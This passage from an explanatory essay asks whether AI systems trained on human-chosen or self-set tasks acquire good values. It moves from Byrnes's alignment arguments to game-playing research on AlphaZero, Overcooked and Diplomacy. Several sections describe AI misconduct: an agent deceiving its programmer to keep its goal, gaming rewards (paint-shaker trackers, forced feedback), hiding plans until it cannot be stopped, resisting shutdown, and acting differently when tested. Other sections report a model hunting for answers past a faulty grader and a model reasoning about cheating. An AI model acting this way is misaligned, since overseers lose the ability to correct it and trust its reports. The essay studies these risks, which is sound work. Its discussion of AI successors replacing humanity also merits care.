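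Human boredom is different, in Yudkowsky's view, because people value variety even when repetition would bring more reward. In *Complex Novelty* (2008) he adds that the variety has to teach something. Carving a hundred thousand table legs produces that many different objects but teaches very little after the first few. A reward for learning progress, used as a final goal, would give a machine something like this boredom, but it wouldn't guarantee that the machine learned anything worthwhile, as the robot with its forks shows. Yudkowsky also doesn't think boredom is enough. His *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that removing any one of several human values could eliminate nearly everything of value, and a mind with only curiosity would lack almost all of those values.

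### Curious successors

The value of a curious mind depends partly on what kind of value is meant. In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between an AI whose suffering matters and one that would be a "good successor", meaning that a future arranged to satisfy its preferences would be a good one. A being can have either property without the other. Cats, for example, can suffer, but few people would want them to control the future.

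Musk's most recent remarks concern the first property. He told the Tesla owners he had found in Grok's training records that a grading program marked correct answers as wrong, and that the model then searched repeatedly for an answer that would pass. He said the reasoning reads like that of a person answering at gunpoint, and that a superintelligence should not come to feel that people have treated it unfairly. If Grok has feelings, this counts against human-chosen tasks with bad answer keys. But a model that has learned from human writing would produce desperate-sounding text under pressure whether or not it felt anything, so the records can't show whether Grok has feelings. A curiosity reward isn't better evidence of feelings, since a program can compute its prediction error without enjoying it.

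Christiano is wary about the second property. He thinks people may be too quick to feel sympathy for machines, and a playful machine would make this more likely. One reason he considers for handing the future to minds with different values is that they would have done the same for us if our positions were reversed. Curiosity has no bearing on whether they would, because a mind could be very curious and still never return a favour.

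Sutton takes a more welcoming view. In his 2023 talk *AI Succession* and in a 2025 interview, he argues that humanity has no single authority that could agree on a halt, that researchers will figure out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain the most resources and power. He thinks people could see these successors as their offspring and be proud of them. The four steps concern only whether succession will happen. The argument that it would be good depends on people having reason to be proud, and parents are usually proud of their children for more than their intelligence.

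Schmidhuber is equally hopeful. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he says that AIs which set their own goals will become smarter than those that only imitate people. He expects them to go where most of the matter and energy is, and hopes that in the long term they will make the entire cosmos intelligent, though people will not be able to follow. Musk told Patel that he wants to maximise the future reach of consciousness and intelligence, ideally with humans included. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk and Other Recent Elon Musk Things*, takes this to mean that Musk would be content with conscious, intelligent machines whether or not people survived. That reading is harsher than Musk's words, since he also called himself "very pro-human" in the interview. But if intelligence is valuable wherever it occurs, enough intelligent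 machines could outweigh the loss of humanity.

Someone can accept the second claim without going that far. A universe with curious machines could be better than an empty one and still much worse than one where people were alive too. Valuing curiosity doesn't require giving up other values for it, and people seldom do so with children, whose curiosity they prize. When The Hindu asked Schmidhuber whether a machine could learn ethics, he compared it to a child whose parents let it play and explore freely but punish it for burning ants with a lens.

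## The case that neither kind of task supplies good values

People who hold the fifth position think that practice at tasks makes a system more capable, whoever sets the tasks, but that concern for people has to come from somewhere else. On this view, the choice between human-chosen and self-set tasks mainly affects ability. A child who is punished for burning ants may learn that ants should not suffer, or only that it is unwise to burn them while a parent is watching. Which lesson the child learns depends a good deal on whether the child already minds causing pain, and people who hold this position think the same is true of machines.

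### Why a skilled healer need not care

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the underlying idea the *orthogonality thesis*. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Because the thesis is about what is possible, it doesn't imply that a machine's goals will be random, and some kinds of training may make good goals far more likely than others. But if the thesis is true, we can't rely on greater intelligence alone to give a machine good goals.

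Suppose a developer trains a model to cure cancer and rewards it for shrinking tumours. The model will learn a lot about patients, including what hurts them, what frightens them and when they stop taking their pills. This knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to harm them. People chose the task because they care about the sick, but the reward depends only on whether tumours shrink. It trains the model to use what it knows for that purpose, but doesn't train it to care about a patient's pain unless the pain affects the score.

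Steven Byrnes, who has worked for years on how to give reinforcement learners good motives, argues that learning what someone wants does not by itself make the learner want it. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), an observer sees Ahmed line up and get an ice cream a few minutes later. The observer now knows what Ahmed wanted and how to get it, but will join the queue only if he already likes ice cream. Most people also pick up a slight wish to do as Ahmed does, especially if they admire him. Byrnes attributes that wish to innate social drives that a machine would lack.

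Some philosophers reply that a sufficiently rational mind would recognise moral truths and be moved by them. Others hope, more modestly, that a clever machine will understand what its designers meant. Byrnes agrees that it will, but in *The technical alignment problem* (revised in 2026) he denies that understanding is enough. In a thought experiment he borrows from Scott Alexander, aliens prove that they created us and explain that they meant us to eat our children. We would understand them perfectly and still refuse. The example shows that understanding a designer's wishes doesn't make anyone share them. It doesn't settle the philosophers' claim, since our refusal might itself be a response to a moral truth.

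A worthy goal can also be dangerous. Byrnes imagines a machine that wants above all to cure cancer and sees its programmer open her laptop to give it a different job. If it lets her, cancer is less likely to be cured, so it has a reason to deceive her. For similar reasons, it would want money, influence and more copies of itself. The argument applies to machines that care how the world turns out weeks or months ahead and can plan for it. Byrnes thinks a capable machine could also care about other things. People have preferences about how they act, such as not wanting to lie, and have still built science and a world economy.

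### Rewards that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from the consequences of their actions, and they have a proposal for keeping such agents tied to what users want. The world is full of measurable quantities that could serve as rewards, from exam results and profits to carbon dioxide levels. Silver and Sutton accept that an agent devoted to just one of them would be hard to steer. They suggest a neural network that observes the agent's dealings with the user and the world, and picks or combines measurements to suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, a simple version might be:

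reward = *a* × heart-rate score + *b* × hours of sleep + *c* × steps taken

The agent learns by trial and error to raise this total, while the user's feedback, such as how satisfied they are, adjusts *a*, *b* and *c*. The optimisation therefore has two levels, with the user's feedback as the upper goal and the measurements as the lower one. The agent can learn from the measurements all day and needs only occasional feedback from the user.

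Silver and Sutton think this could make agents safer in one respect, because users could correct a bad reward before it did much damage. Their example is the well-known thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips turns the whole Earth into them. Under their scheme, signs of human concern would change the reward long before that happened. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise those goals when somebody exploits them. They also expect any runaway self-improvement to be slower because real experiments take time.

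Silver and Sutton write that nothing guarantees their plan will produce perfect alignment. People have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods, they write, and systems that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. Silver said on a DeepMind podcast that the plan would need an enormous amount of research.

Byrnes accepts much of what the essay predicts about ability and rejects the plan for motives. He asks how a very capable agent could raise each number without giving the user what they wanted:

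| What the user wants | What the reward measures | How the agent could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| More exercise | Steps on a wearable tracker | Strap the tracker to a paint shaker |
| Better sleep | Hours asleep | Drug the user |
| To speak Spanish in five years | An exam result | Bribe or threaten the examiner |
| An agent they are happy with | The user's feedback | Force the user to give good feedback |

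The last row matters most, because the plan relies on feedback to correct the other three. Byrnes pictures the upper level as a pair of buttons marked "good" and "bad", which set the weights on a hundred measurements. He calls the set of possible mixtures a "100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help if every one would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible.

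Silver and Sutton could answer that the user would object as soon as the tracker went into the paint shaker. Engineers already work this way. They train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, and change the reward. Byrnes agrees that this works now and will keep working for some time. He expects it to fail once an agent can predict how its programmers will react and plan around them. An agent that expected an objection could hide what it was doing until nobody could stop it.

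So the two sides disagree about timing more than about whether rewards have loopholes. If users correct an agent often while it is still weak, it might learn aims that it won't later try to hide. Silver and Sutton give no reason to be confident of this, though Byrnes doesn't prove it impossible. Today's fitness apps can't force anyone onto a treadmill, but the plan is meant for agents with superhuman abilities, so it has to work even when the agent can anticipate being corrected.

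One way to reduce the risk is to reward only quick results, such as better fitness over the next hour. An agent with such a short horizon would gain little from a plot that took months. But it also couldn't help anyone learn Spanish over several years, which is the kind of service Silver and Sutton propose.

The agent might not even pursue the reward it was given. Byrnes points to people who refuse to try an addictive drug because they foresee the addiction and don't want it, even though the drug would strongly activate their brain's reward system. Some alcoholics go further and take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which amounts to editing their own reward. This is wise from the person's point of view, but the same behaviour in a machine would alarm a designer who was relying on the reward to shape its aims.

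### Building the values in

If tasks don't supply values, a designer could try to install them separately. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed something like this in a 2022 paper on autonomous machines. His design has an *intrinsic cost*, a part of the machine that computes its discomfort from moment to moment. The machine tries to keep its discomfort low over the long run. Low battery, physical damage and dangerous heat would raise the cost. New experiences, human company, praise and the sight of happy people nearby would lower it. LeCun wanted this part to be unchangeable so that the machine could not drift towards bad behaviour.

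Byrnes argues in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that the listed drives of hunger, pain and curiosity all give the machine reasons to escape control, because people might not recharge it, might hurt it, or might fail to give it anything interesting to do. Treating the machine well would not solve this. A person without a conscience also feels hunger, pain and curiosity, and may return kindness only while doing so is useful.

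The terms for kindness would have to outweigh these drives. LeCun describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes works out how an engineer might build them. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is joyful or in pain. A neural network learns to predict the ratings, and the engineer then freezes the network and puts it inside the intrinsic cost.

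Suppose the robot straps people into beds and gives them endless heroin, and they thank it for keeping the drip running. The scene has company, joy and praise, and nobody is in pain, so the network might give it close to full marks. The robot might also discover that films of happy people score well, and that certain odd textures in a film score even higher because the network misjudges them. A frozen network can't learn from such mistakes. The robot would in effect be searching for them, since it couldn't tell a plan that the network overrates from an unusually good one.

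Byrnes says this may not be what LeCun had in mind, and a better set of ratings would probably catch the heroin. But engineers would have to think of each such case in advance. Byrnes believes a solution probably exists, because most people are born with drives that make them care about others. Nobody yet knows how the brain produces those drives, so nobody can copy them into code.

He also doubts that practice at cooperation would teach good values. If cooperating benefits a selfish agent in 95% of situations, the agent will learn to cooperate in those and to recognise the other 5%. He mentions that psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths empathy ended up teaching them to fake it better. This is the strongest reason to doubt that human-chosen tasks teach good values. A model that spends years serving customers well learns what good service looks like, but it could learn that without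 caring about them.

### Curiosity as a temporary aid

Byrnes agrees with the supporters of self-set tasks that curiosity is useful, and perhaps essential, while a machine is still learning. A beginner doesn't know which facts will matter, so a reward for exploring makes it gather many. But a machine that keeps valuing discovery for its own sake will eventually have to choose between discovery and something people need. In Byrnes's example, a machine fascinated by the digits of pi covers the Earth with computers to calculate more of them.

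A reward for learning progress would avoid that particular disaster but not the conflict, since the machine could take up some other endless subject.

Byrnes thinks developers could switch off the curiosity reward once the machine was smart enough to understand why information is useful. It could then seek information to serve its other goals, as people read a dull manual when they need the boiler to work. Similarly, AlphaZero learned to protect its queen without a separate reward for doing so. He expects the machine would by then work better without the distraction of a curiosity drive. He disagrees with those who would keep curiosity as a final goal because they think it protects people.

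It would be hard to know when to switch off the machine's curiosity. The machine might never learn enough if engineers did this too early, but if they waited too long, it might already want to keep its curiosity and resist the change. Engineers usually find such settings by trying several and comparing the results, which is risky if some of the machines are trying to deceive them.

### What pretraining may already supply

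The best reply to all this is that today's leading systems start from an enormous amount of human writing, not as blank machines with only a reward to learn from. Byrnes himself explains why this matters. A reinforcement learner that watches someone help a stranger learns a fact about the world, whereas a language model that reads about it in pretraining becomes more likely to produce those words in that context. The model learns to imitate directly, without any reward. Byrnes therefore thinks that when a current model seems nice, this is some evidence that it really is, though he adds several caveats.

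If he is right, the human prior may affect a system's values more than the source of its tasks does. Later training can also build on the concepts of honesty, cruelty and fairness that a language model has before anyone gives it a reward. A developer can try to attach the model's motives to these concepts and doesn't have to invent them in code. By contrast, evolution could not make our ancestors care directly about spreading their genes, because they had no such concept, so it gave them hunger and lust, which led them to spread their genes indirectly.

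Optimists add that developers have found it fairly easy to turn such models into decent assistants. They say that anyone who counts a chatbot's strange threats as bad news about alignment should also count the millions of ordinary, helpful conversations as good news. Pessimists can answer that the models are still strange. OpenAI has published reasoning in which a model, deciding whether to cheat on a task, repeats garbled phrases about illusions and hidden watchers. No person thinks like that, and it's hard to be sure from reading it what the model's goals are.

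A human-like mind might not be safe either. People don't usually let others switch them off or rewrite their personalities, and a model that closely resembles us might object to both. Its situation would also be unlike anything in the writing it learned from. A person who discovered that strangers were copying, testing and retraining them might not stay kind to those people.

A separate question is how human-like a machine's motives need to be. In the old argument for disaster, a machine gains control of everything and pursues its goals as hard as it can, so even a small error in them ruins the future. Few people would trust a human with that much power. Developers are mostly trying to build something more modest, an assistant that follows instructions safely. Such an assistant might refuse an order it thought immoral, as long as it didn't resist being corrected or shut down.

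Image recognition somewhat supports this more relaxed standard. Someone who adds carefully chosen noise to a photograph of a gorilla can make a program classify it as a school bus, a mistake no person would make. The program doesn't see as we do, but it still classifies most new photographs correctly. A machine's values might likewise be odd in a few strange cases but fine in the cases that matter.

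But a powerful planner searches through possible actions for the ones it rates highest, whereas usually nobody is searching for the photographs that fool the program. If the planner's values are slightly wrong, its search will tend to find actions that it rates too highly, just as LeCun's robot found the textures. A firm rule against resisting shutdown may hold up better than a goal, because the machine only has to reject certain actions, not maximise anything. But it could still look for an action that has the same effect as resisting shutdown without quite breaking the rule. Optimists hope to cover enough of these neighbouring cases, and they can test models on many of them, provided the models don't behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

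Experiments on learned goals can test how long the humane base survives later training. Byrnes expected its protection to weaken as reinforcement learning played a larger part in training. His revised essay also argues that the imitation learning that makes language models sensible keeps them from working things out far beyond what people already know. The mathematical results of 2026 count against that limit. Perhaps great ability and a humane start can go together, or perhaps the extra ability came from reinforcement learning, in which case his warnings already apply to the leading models.

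*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) predicts that the old failures will return in the next generation of learning machines, because engineers write reward functions in code rather than ordinary language. This is less clear-cut than it was for older systems, because a language model can now judge by a standard written in English. But such a standard doesn't guarantee that the failures will be avoided, as the example of the NetHack agent and the yellow mold showed.

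None of this offers reassurance about machines that learn without human text. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience "rather than from us", as Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* puts it. Silver's company has similar plans. If their systems really start without a human prior, those systems will need some other source of concern for people.

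### Keeping people out of the tasks

If nobody knows how to make a machine care about people, it may be safer for the machine to know as little about them as possible. Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They observe that most safety research instead has machines build *human models*, for example by learning what people value from what they say, do and approve of. They want researchers to put more effort into designs that work without such models, alongside the usual approach.

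They expect such a machine to be worse at manipulation. A system that knows only about steel and concrete can design a bad bridge, but it can't tailor the report to the inspector's weaknesses. The inspector's approval is therefore good evidence that the bridge will stand. It is weaker evidence when the designer can predict what inspectors like to see.

The other benefit is fewer *near misses*, where a machine aims at something close to human values but slightly wrong. For example, LeCun's robot kept its victims alive on heroin drips only because it valued signs of human happiness. A machine with no concept of happiness might destroy people by taking over the land they live on, but it would have no reason to keep them alive on drips.

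Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, turned the idea into a training plan in 2020 and called it *STEM AI*, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems from those fields and inspect its internal workings to check that it was not modeling anything beyond them. People could choose the tasks, as long as none of the problems was about people. Tasks that a system sets itself could also qualify, and AlphaZero came close. The Absolute Zero Reasoner would not qualify because of its pretraining, even though its puzzles are abstract.

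This would make the system much less useful. It might find a new alloy, prove a theorem, or propose a molecule that blocks a cancer protein, but it could not comfort a patient, teach a class, or do most of the office work in GDPval. It would also struggle with vague requests, because guessing what someone means requires some idea of how people think. A company that accepted these limits would be competing with others that did not, so the plan probably needs either an international agreement or one developer with a very large lead.

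Keeping a system ignorant of what people like also conflicts with supervising it, which is another way to keep it safe. If people supervise a system's reasoning and reward what they like, the system has a reason to learn what that is. Developers would have to give up much of that supervision to keep the system ignorant, and the supervision might have protected them better than the ignorance does.

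Even then, the system might not stay ignorant of people. Mathematical problems carry traces of the people who wrote them, such as their notation, the examples they find natural, and the mistakes in their answer keys. A system good enough to discover new physics could probably infer that somebody had built its computer and was setting its exercises. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models seems difficult. But a system could know roughly that it has makers without knowing their fears and vanities in detail, so the plan might reduce the danger without removing it.

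The leading developers have done the opposite of what Kumar and Garrabrant propose, training their models on as much human writing as they could get. Following the proposal would mean giving up that head start and whatever decency the models learned from the writing. The resulting machine would be less able to deceive its developers, but they would still not have given it any reason to care about people.

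## Do systems trained without human examples think in unfamiliar ways?

A machine that never learned about people might still think rather like a person. Gravity and multiplication work the same way for everybody, so a learner could arrive at familiar ideas by working on the same problems. Games are the best place to check this, because researchers can train one system on records of human play and another without them, under the same rules, and compare the results. Nobody can do this with today's leading language models, because they all start from human text.

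DeepMind's original AlphaGo learned Go starting from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none and became the stronger player. But playing better doesn't necessarily mean thinking in unfamiliar ways, and a system trained on human games can also surprise people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) recall in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* that AlphaGo's 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol astonished Lee and the commentators. To find out whether a self-taught system thinks differently, researchers have to look inside it or give it a human partner.

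### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and from games against itself, yet much of what it computes would be familiar to any chess player. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, showed this with a method called *probing*. The team, which included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, fed the network many positions and recorded the activity of its units. Then they picked something a player would notice about a position, such as how safe the king is or whether there is a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop). They tried to predict it with a weighted sum:

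estimate of the concept = w₁ × activity of unit 1 + w₂ × activity of unit 2 + …

The weights are the ones that give the best estimates on a set of known positions. If estimates from an inner layer of the network are better than estimates from the raw board, the network has probably computed something close to the concept.

Many human concepts passed this test, and the researchers also tracked how they developed during training. Early on, AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning depended mainly on *material*, meaning the pieces each side still had. King safety and mobility became important only later, much as a beginner learns what the pieces are worth before learning where to put them. The concepts developed in a very similar way in a second training run, which suggests that they arise from chess itself. However, AlphaZero's development did not follow the history of human chess.

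A probe can find only the concepts somebody thought to look for, and its estimates of those tended to be incomplete. Probing also measures only correlation, so a concept might be readable from the network's activity without affecting its moves.

### Ideas that grandmasters had to learn

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas that people do not already have. They first compared the network's activity on human games with its activity on its own games. The positions in the two sets were about equally varied, but in one late layer the activity varied in 7,857 independent directions for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, a hint that AlphaZero's games contained something the human games lacked.

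They then looked for directions in this activity that corresponded to particular plans. They kept a direction only if another network could learn the plan from examples, and if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games did. For each direction they kept, they chose positions that illustrated it and used them as puzzles.

Four of the world's best grandmasters tried some of the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move.

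| Grandmaster | Right before studying | Right after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The players' combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52. That is encouraging but far from conclusive, because the later puzzles may have been easier and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions. However, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the later puzzles and then chose a different one, so their scores may understate what they learned.

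The ideas were made of familiar parts. In one position, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats. Strong players know this trick, but AlphaZero uses it to prepare for a line in which, a few moves later, it gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight and continues developing its other pieces. The sacrifice works only because the pawn has moved. In another position, AlphaZero plans to push a pawn in front of its own king, which a grandmaster called "not natural". Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn which ideas belong in which kinds of position, while AlphaZero never acquired such habits and so combines ideas more freely.

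This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from self-taught machines. However, the researchers had already discarded every idea that another network could not learn from examples, so the experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's play is beyond what people can learn.

### Partners that expect a copy of themselves

AlphaZero can play well even if its opponents don't understand it. In a two-player game where one side wins exactly what the other loses, there is a strategy that will not lose on average from a fair start, whatever the opponent does. Self-play can find this strategy without knowledge of people, and human mistakes can only improve the machine's result.

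*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains how a person's mistakes can help a machine in competition but hurt it in cooperation. In the paper's competitive example, the machine plans for a reward of 3 against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative example, it picks the option that would bring 8 if its partner played perfectly, but the person makes a different choice and they get 1.

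Self-play also produces less variety when the players cooperate than when they compete. In a competition, each improvement by one player gives the other a new problem. But once two cooperating copies settle on a routine, training doesn't push them to change it, because neither gains by changing alone. They may never find other routines that work just as well.

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it. Agents that had trained only with other agents did very well together. The researchers also built a rough imitation of human players from about 16 recorded games per kitchen and trained another agent to work with it. They had 60 people play, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitation scored higher than the others in three of the five kitchens and about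 matched the best of them in the other two.

The self-play agents coordinated poorly with people. In a kitchen with two pots, one agent used only the top pot and waited for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents acted as if everyone would go round in one particular direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

Agents can also learn to work well with people without human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play agents separately and saved each one at the start, middle and end of its training. A new agent then learned to work with all of these partners, which ranged from clumsy to expert. In a study with 114 people, it scored higher than an agent trained with an imitation of human players, and people preferred it. It also used the two pots about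 as evenly as people do. When the clumsy partners were left out of training, the agent's deliveries alongside a simulated human fell from 10.6 per game to 4.7.

That was a win over a weak rival, since the imitation was based on at most five recorded games per kitchen. Still, it showed that an agent can learn to adapt to people without encountering any in training.

Carroll and colleagues had wondered whether varying the kitchen would also help, and Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their agent practised only with a copy of itself, but in kitchens drawn from a vast number of computer-generated layouts. Eighty people then played in two kitchens that were new to the agent. It outscored an agent trained by Strouse's method but scored below one trained by E3T, the best existing method. Both of those agents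 had practised in the two kitchens. People rated the new agent a better partner than the E3T agent, and it collided with them less often than any other agent did. Jha and colleagues think it had learned a general norm of keeping out of other people's way.

The newest study, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), combines the two remedies by training an agent with many partners in many kitchens. When 73 people each played with six kinds of agent, this one scored highest, and people found it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

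Agents that had each practised alone in varied kitchens still developed arbitrary habits, though. When the researchers put them in the same situation, holding an onion just below a pot, some preferred to move left and others to turn to the pot. In a simpler game, two agents had to meet at one of two goals. With a new partner and new goal positions, an agent that had trained only with itself scored about half as much as one that had trained with many partners. So variety can teach an agent to adjust to other people's habits.

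### Diplomacy with and without human games

The board game Diplomacy combines competition and cooperation. Seven players fight over a map of Europe, and a player needs 18 of its 34 supply centres to win. Nobody can get far without support from a rival's units. In the version that researchers use, players can't talk, so they have to guess one another's intentions from their moves.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without any human games. It was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, where cooperation is useless. In the seven-player game, each kind of agent was good at Diplomacy as its own group played it. An agent based on human data did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also underperformed against six agents based on human data.

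The same team's next project, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), kept self-play but added a penalty for departing from human play. They first trained a network to imitate human games, so that it gives each move the probability that a person would choose it. Call that probability *h*, and call the agent's own probability of choosing the move *p*. The agent then tries to maximise:

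expected score − λ × (sum over all moves of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *h*))

The sum is zero when the agent plays exactly as people do and grows as the agent puts more weight on moves that people rarely choose. The number λ sets how much the sum counts against the expected score, and the best compromise is to make *p* proportional to *h* × e^(expected score ÷ λ).

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time. Scores run from 0 to 1, and B scores 0.1 higher than A on average.

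| λ | Agent chooses A | Agent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.01 | less than 0.1% | more than 99.9% |

With a large λ, the agent copies people, including their mistakes. With a small λ, it tries to maximize its score and follows human habit only to choose between moves of nearly equal value. This helps with conventions, because when several ways of cooperating are equally good, the agent should pick the one that people expect.

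The researchers had their agents, named Diplodocus, plan with a range of λ values, as if some players stuck closely to human habits and others played mostly for points. The agents themselves played with a small λ, so they could predict human mistakes without having to make them.

Four agents played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the machine. An average player would score about 14%.

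| Agent | Use of human games | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty for departing from them, throughout self-play | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a wider range of λ | 26% |
| BRBot | Learned to beat an imitation of people | 23% |
| DORA | None | 13% |

The margins of error are three or four percentage points, so the ranking of the top three is uncertain, but DORA was clearly behind them. It was roughly an average player in games with people, a modest result for a method that had been superhuman in the two-player game. Three experts judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and all said they would most like to cooperate with a Diplodocus agent.

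Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent that started from human play and then continued with self-play without the penalty. Its moves became less and less like those of people during training. In games among AI agents, it averaged 15%, barely above DORA's 13% and far below the 28% and 29% of the two Diplodocus agents. A human prior can therefore fade when later training doesn't reward keeping it. Byrnes fears that language models could similarly lose the humane habits they pick up in pretraining, although a habit in a board game is much simpler than a moral one.

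### Curious machines and curious people

Researchers based some of their formulas for curiosity on ideas about human curiosity, so curious machines might explore as people do. Burda and colleagues trained agents without scores in 54 games and other simulated environments, and the agents often did what the designers' rewards would have encouraged. But they may only have been following a course that the designers had laid out for human players.

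The agents could make progress with a very crude view of the screen. They predicted a summary of the screen rather than the picture itself, and in many games a summary from an untrained network with random connections was good enough. But learned summaries seemed to carry over better to new levels of Super Mario Bros. Progress in a game is therefore weak evidence that an agent sees the game as people do.

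Competition can lead agents to more recognisable behaviour than curiosity does. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had two teams of agents play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters from the boxes, and the seekers then learned to use the ramps to get over obstacles. The researchers counted six such phases of strategy, each of which put new pressure on the other team. They found that competition produced skills far more relevant to people than curiosity rewards did. An agent rewarded for curiosity can earn its reward from any new arrangement of boxes, whereas a hider needs one that keeps the seekers out. However, the researchers supplied the boxes and ramps, so the agents rediscovered uses for tools but did not invent the tools.

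Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, compared agents with people more directly. They computed three intrinsic objectives from agents' behaviour in four game environments and checked how strongly each correlated with the game's reward and with the agents' similarity to human players. All three correlated more strongly with human similarity than with reward. The correlations with human similarity were between 0.56 and 0.96, except for 0.44 for *empowerment* (how much control an agent's actions give it over what happens next) in the game Seaquest. People evidently do more in a game than collect points, but these correlations do not establish which objective, if any, they pursue.

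Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, watched people explore. They let 24 adults and 26 children aged eight or over play Crafter, the Minecraft-like game in which OMNI was tried, for up to 20 minutes without telling them what the goal was. They also trained agents on two intrinsic rewards, and others on a reward for staying alive and unlocking the game's achievements. They then scored everyone on three measures:

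- **Entropy** is the variety of situations a player gets into.
- **Information gain** is the novelty of what happens when the player tries things.
- **Empowerment** is the player's control over what happens next.

People who discovered more of the game had higher entropy and empowerment, but not reliably higher information gain. The researchers suggest that a player can gain plenty of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. An explorer might therefore do well to look for variety (entropy) first and control (empowerment) later.

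These are correlations too, and skilled players would end up with more control whether or not they sought it. The finding has also changed since earlier abstracts of the study. *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* listed information gain among the measures that matched human exploration, and another abstract, by Du, Kosoy and colleagues (2023), reported that all the measures also matched the success of agents. According to the final paper, the results depend on how one decides whether two situations are the same. It is too early to say which formula is closest to human curiosity.

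The gap in ability is clearer. Adults explored better than the intrinsically motivated agents on every measure, and the agents needed more than 100 times as much play to reach a similar level. Experience must explain part of this, since about half the adults and three-quarters of the children had played Minecraft. But the intrinsic rewards also didn't train the agents well. Agents rewarded for achievements unlocked about as many in each game as adults did, while agents rewarded for entropy ended up with less of it than the other trained agents.

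Many of the children talked to themselves as they played. Those who more often announced a goal, such as "I need meat!", also unlocked more achievements in each game, with a correlation of 0.8. Only ten children talked enough to be included, so this may not hold up. If it does, the children were deciding what they wanted and then going to get it, which a reward for novelty leaves out.

### Where minds converge

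Systems trained without human examples seem to develop concepts like ours when those concepts help solve the problem. In chess, an exposed king is in danger whether or not anyone has written about it, and a ramp helps anyone who wants to get over a wall. Understanding other players can help too. Zhang, Liang and colleagues had their cooking agent predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which is hard to do without anticipating the other cook. They could then infer the partner's skill from the agent's internal activity. But people invented all these games, so the agents were bound to share some of our concepts. A machine that explored a world of its own choosing might share fewer.

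Systems trained without human examples resemble people more in their concepts than in their priorities. AlphaZero represents king safety, for example, but in one position it still plans to push the pawn that shelters its king, because it weighs familiar considerations differently from human players. People can learn some of these judgements if someone extracts and teaches them.

Conventions hardly converge, because many different ones would work equally well. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned the cooperative card game Hanabi together and used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, which no person would understand at first. Language is our largest collection of conventions, and Bakhtin and colleagues point out that agents left to invent their own language would almost certainly not arrive at English.

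Systems trained without human examples also can't learn people's tastes, for a similar reason. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version of Overcooked in which tomato soup takes many more moves to make than onion soup. An agent trained by Strouse's method practises with partners that all play for points, so none of them makes tomato soup. When it meets a person who dislikes onions and is collecting tomatoes, it spoils the soup. More practice with the same kind of partners would not help, because the game's score doesn't reflect that somebody might prefer tomatoes.

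## What language models choose to do when no one sets the task

Language models, unlike the cooking agent that spoiled the tomato soup, have been trained on a great deal of text about what people like, so they might choose tasks that a person would choose. Several research teams have tested this by giving models tools and time but no assignment.

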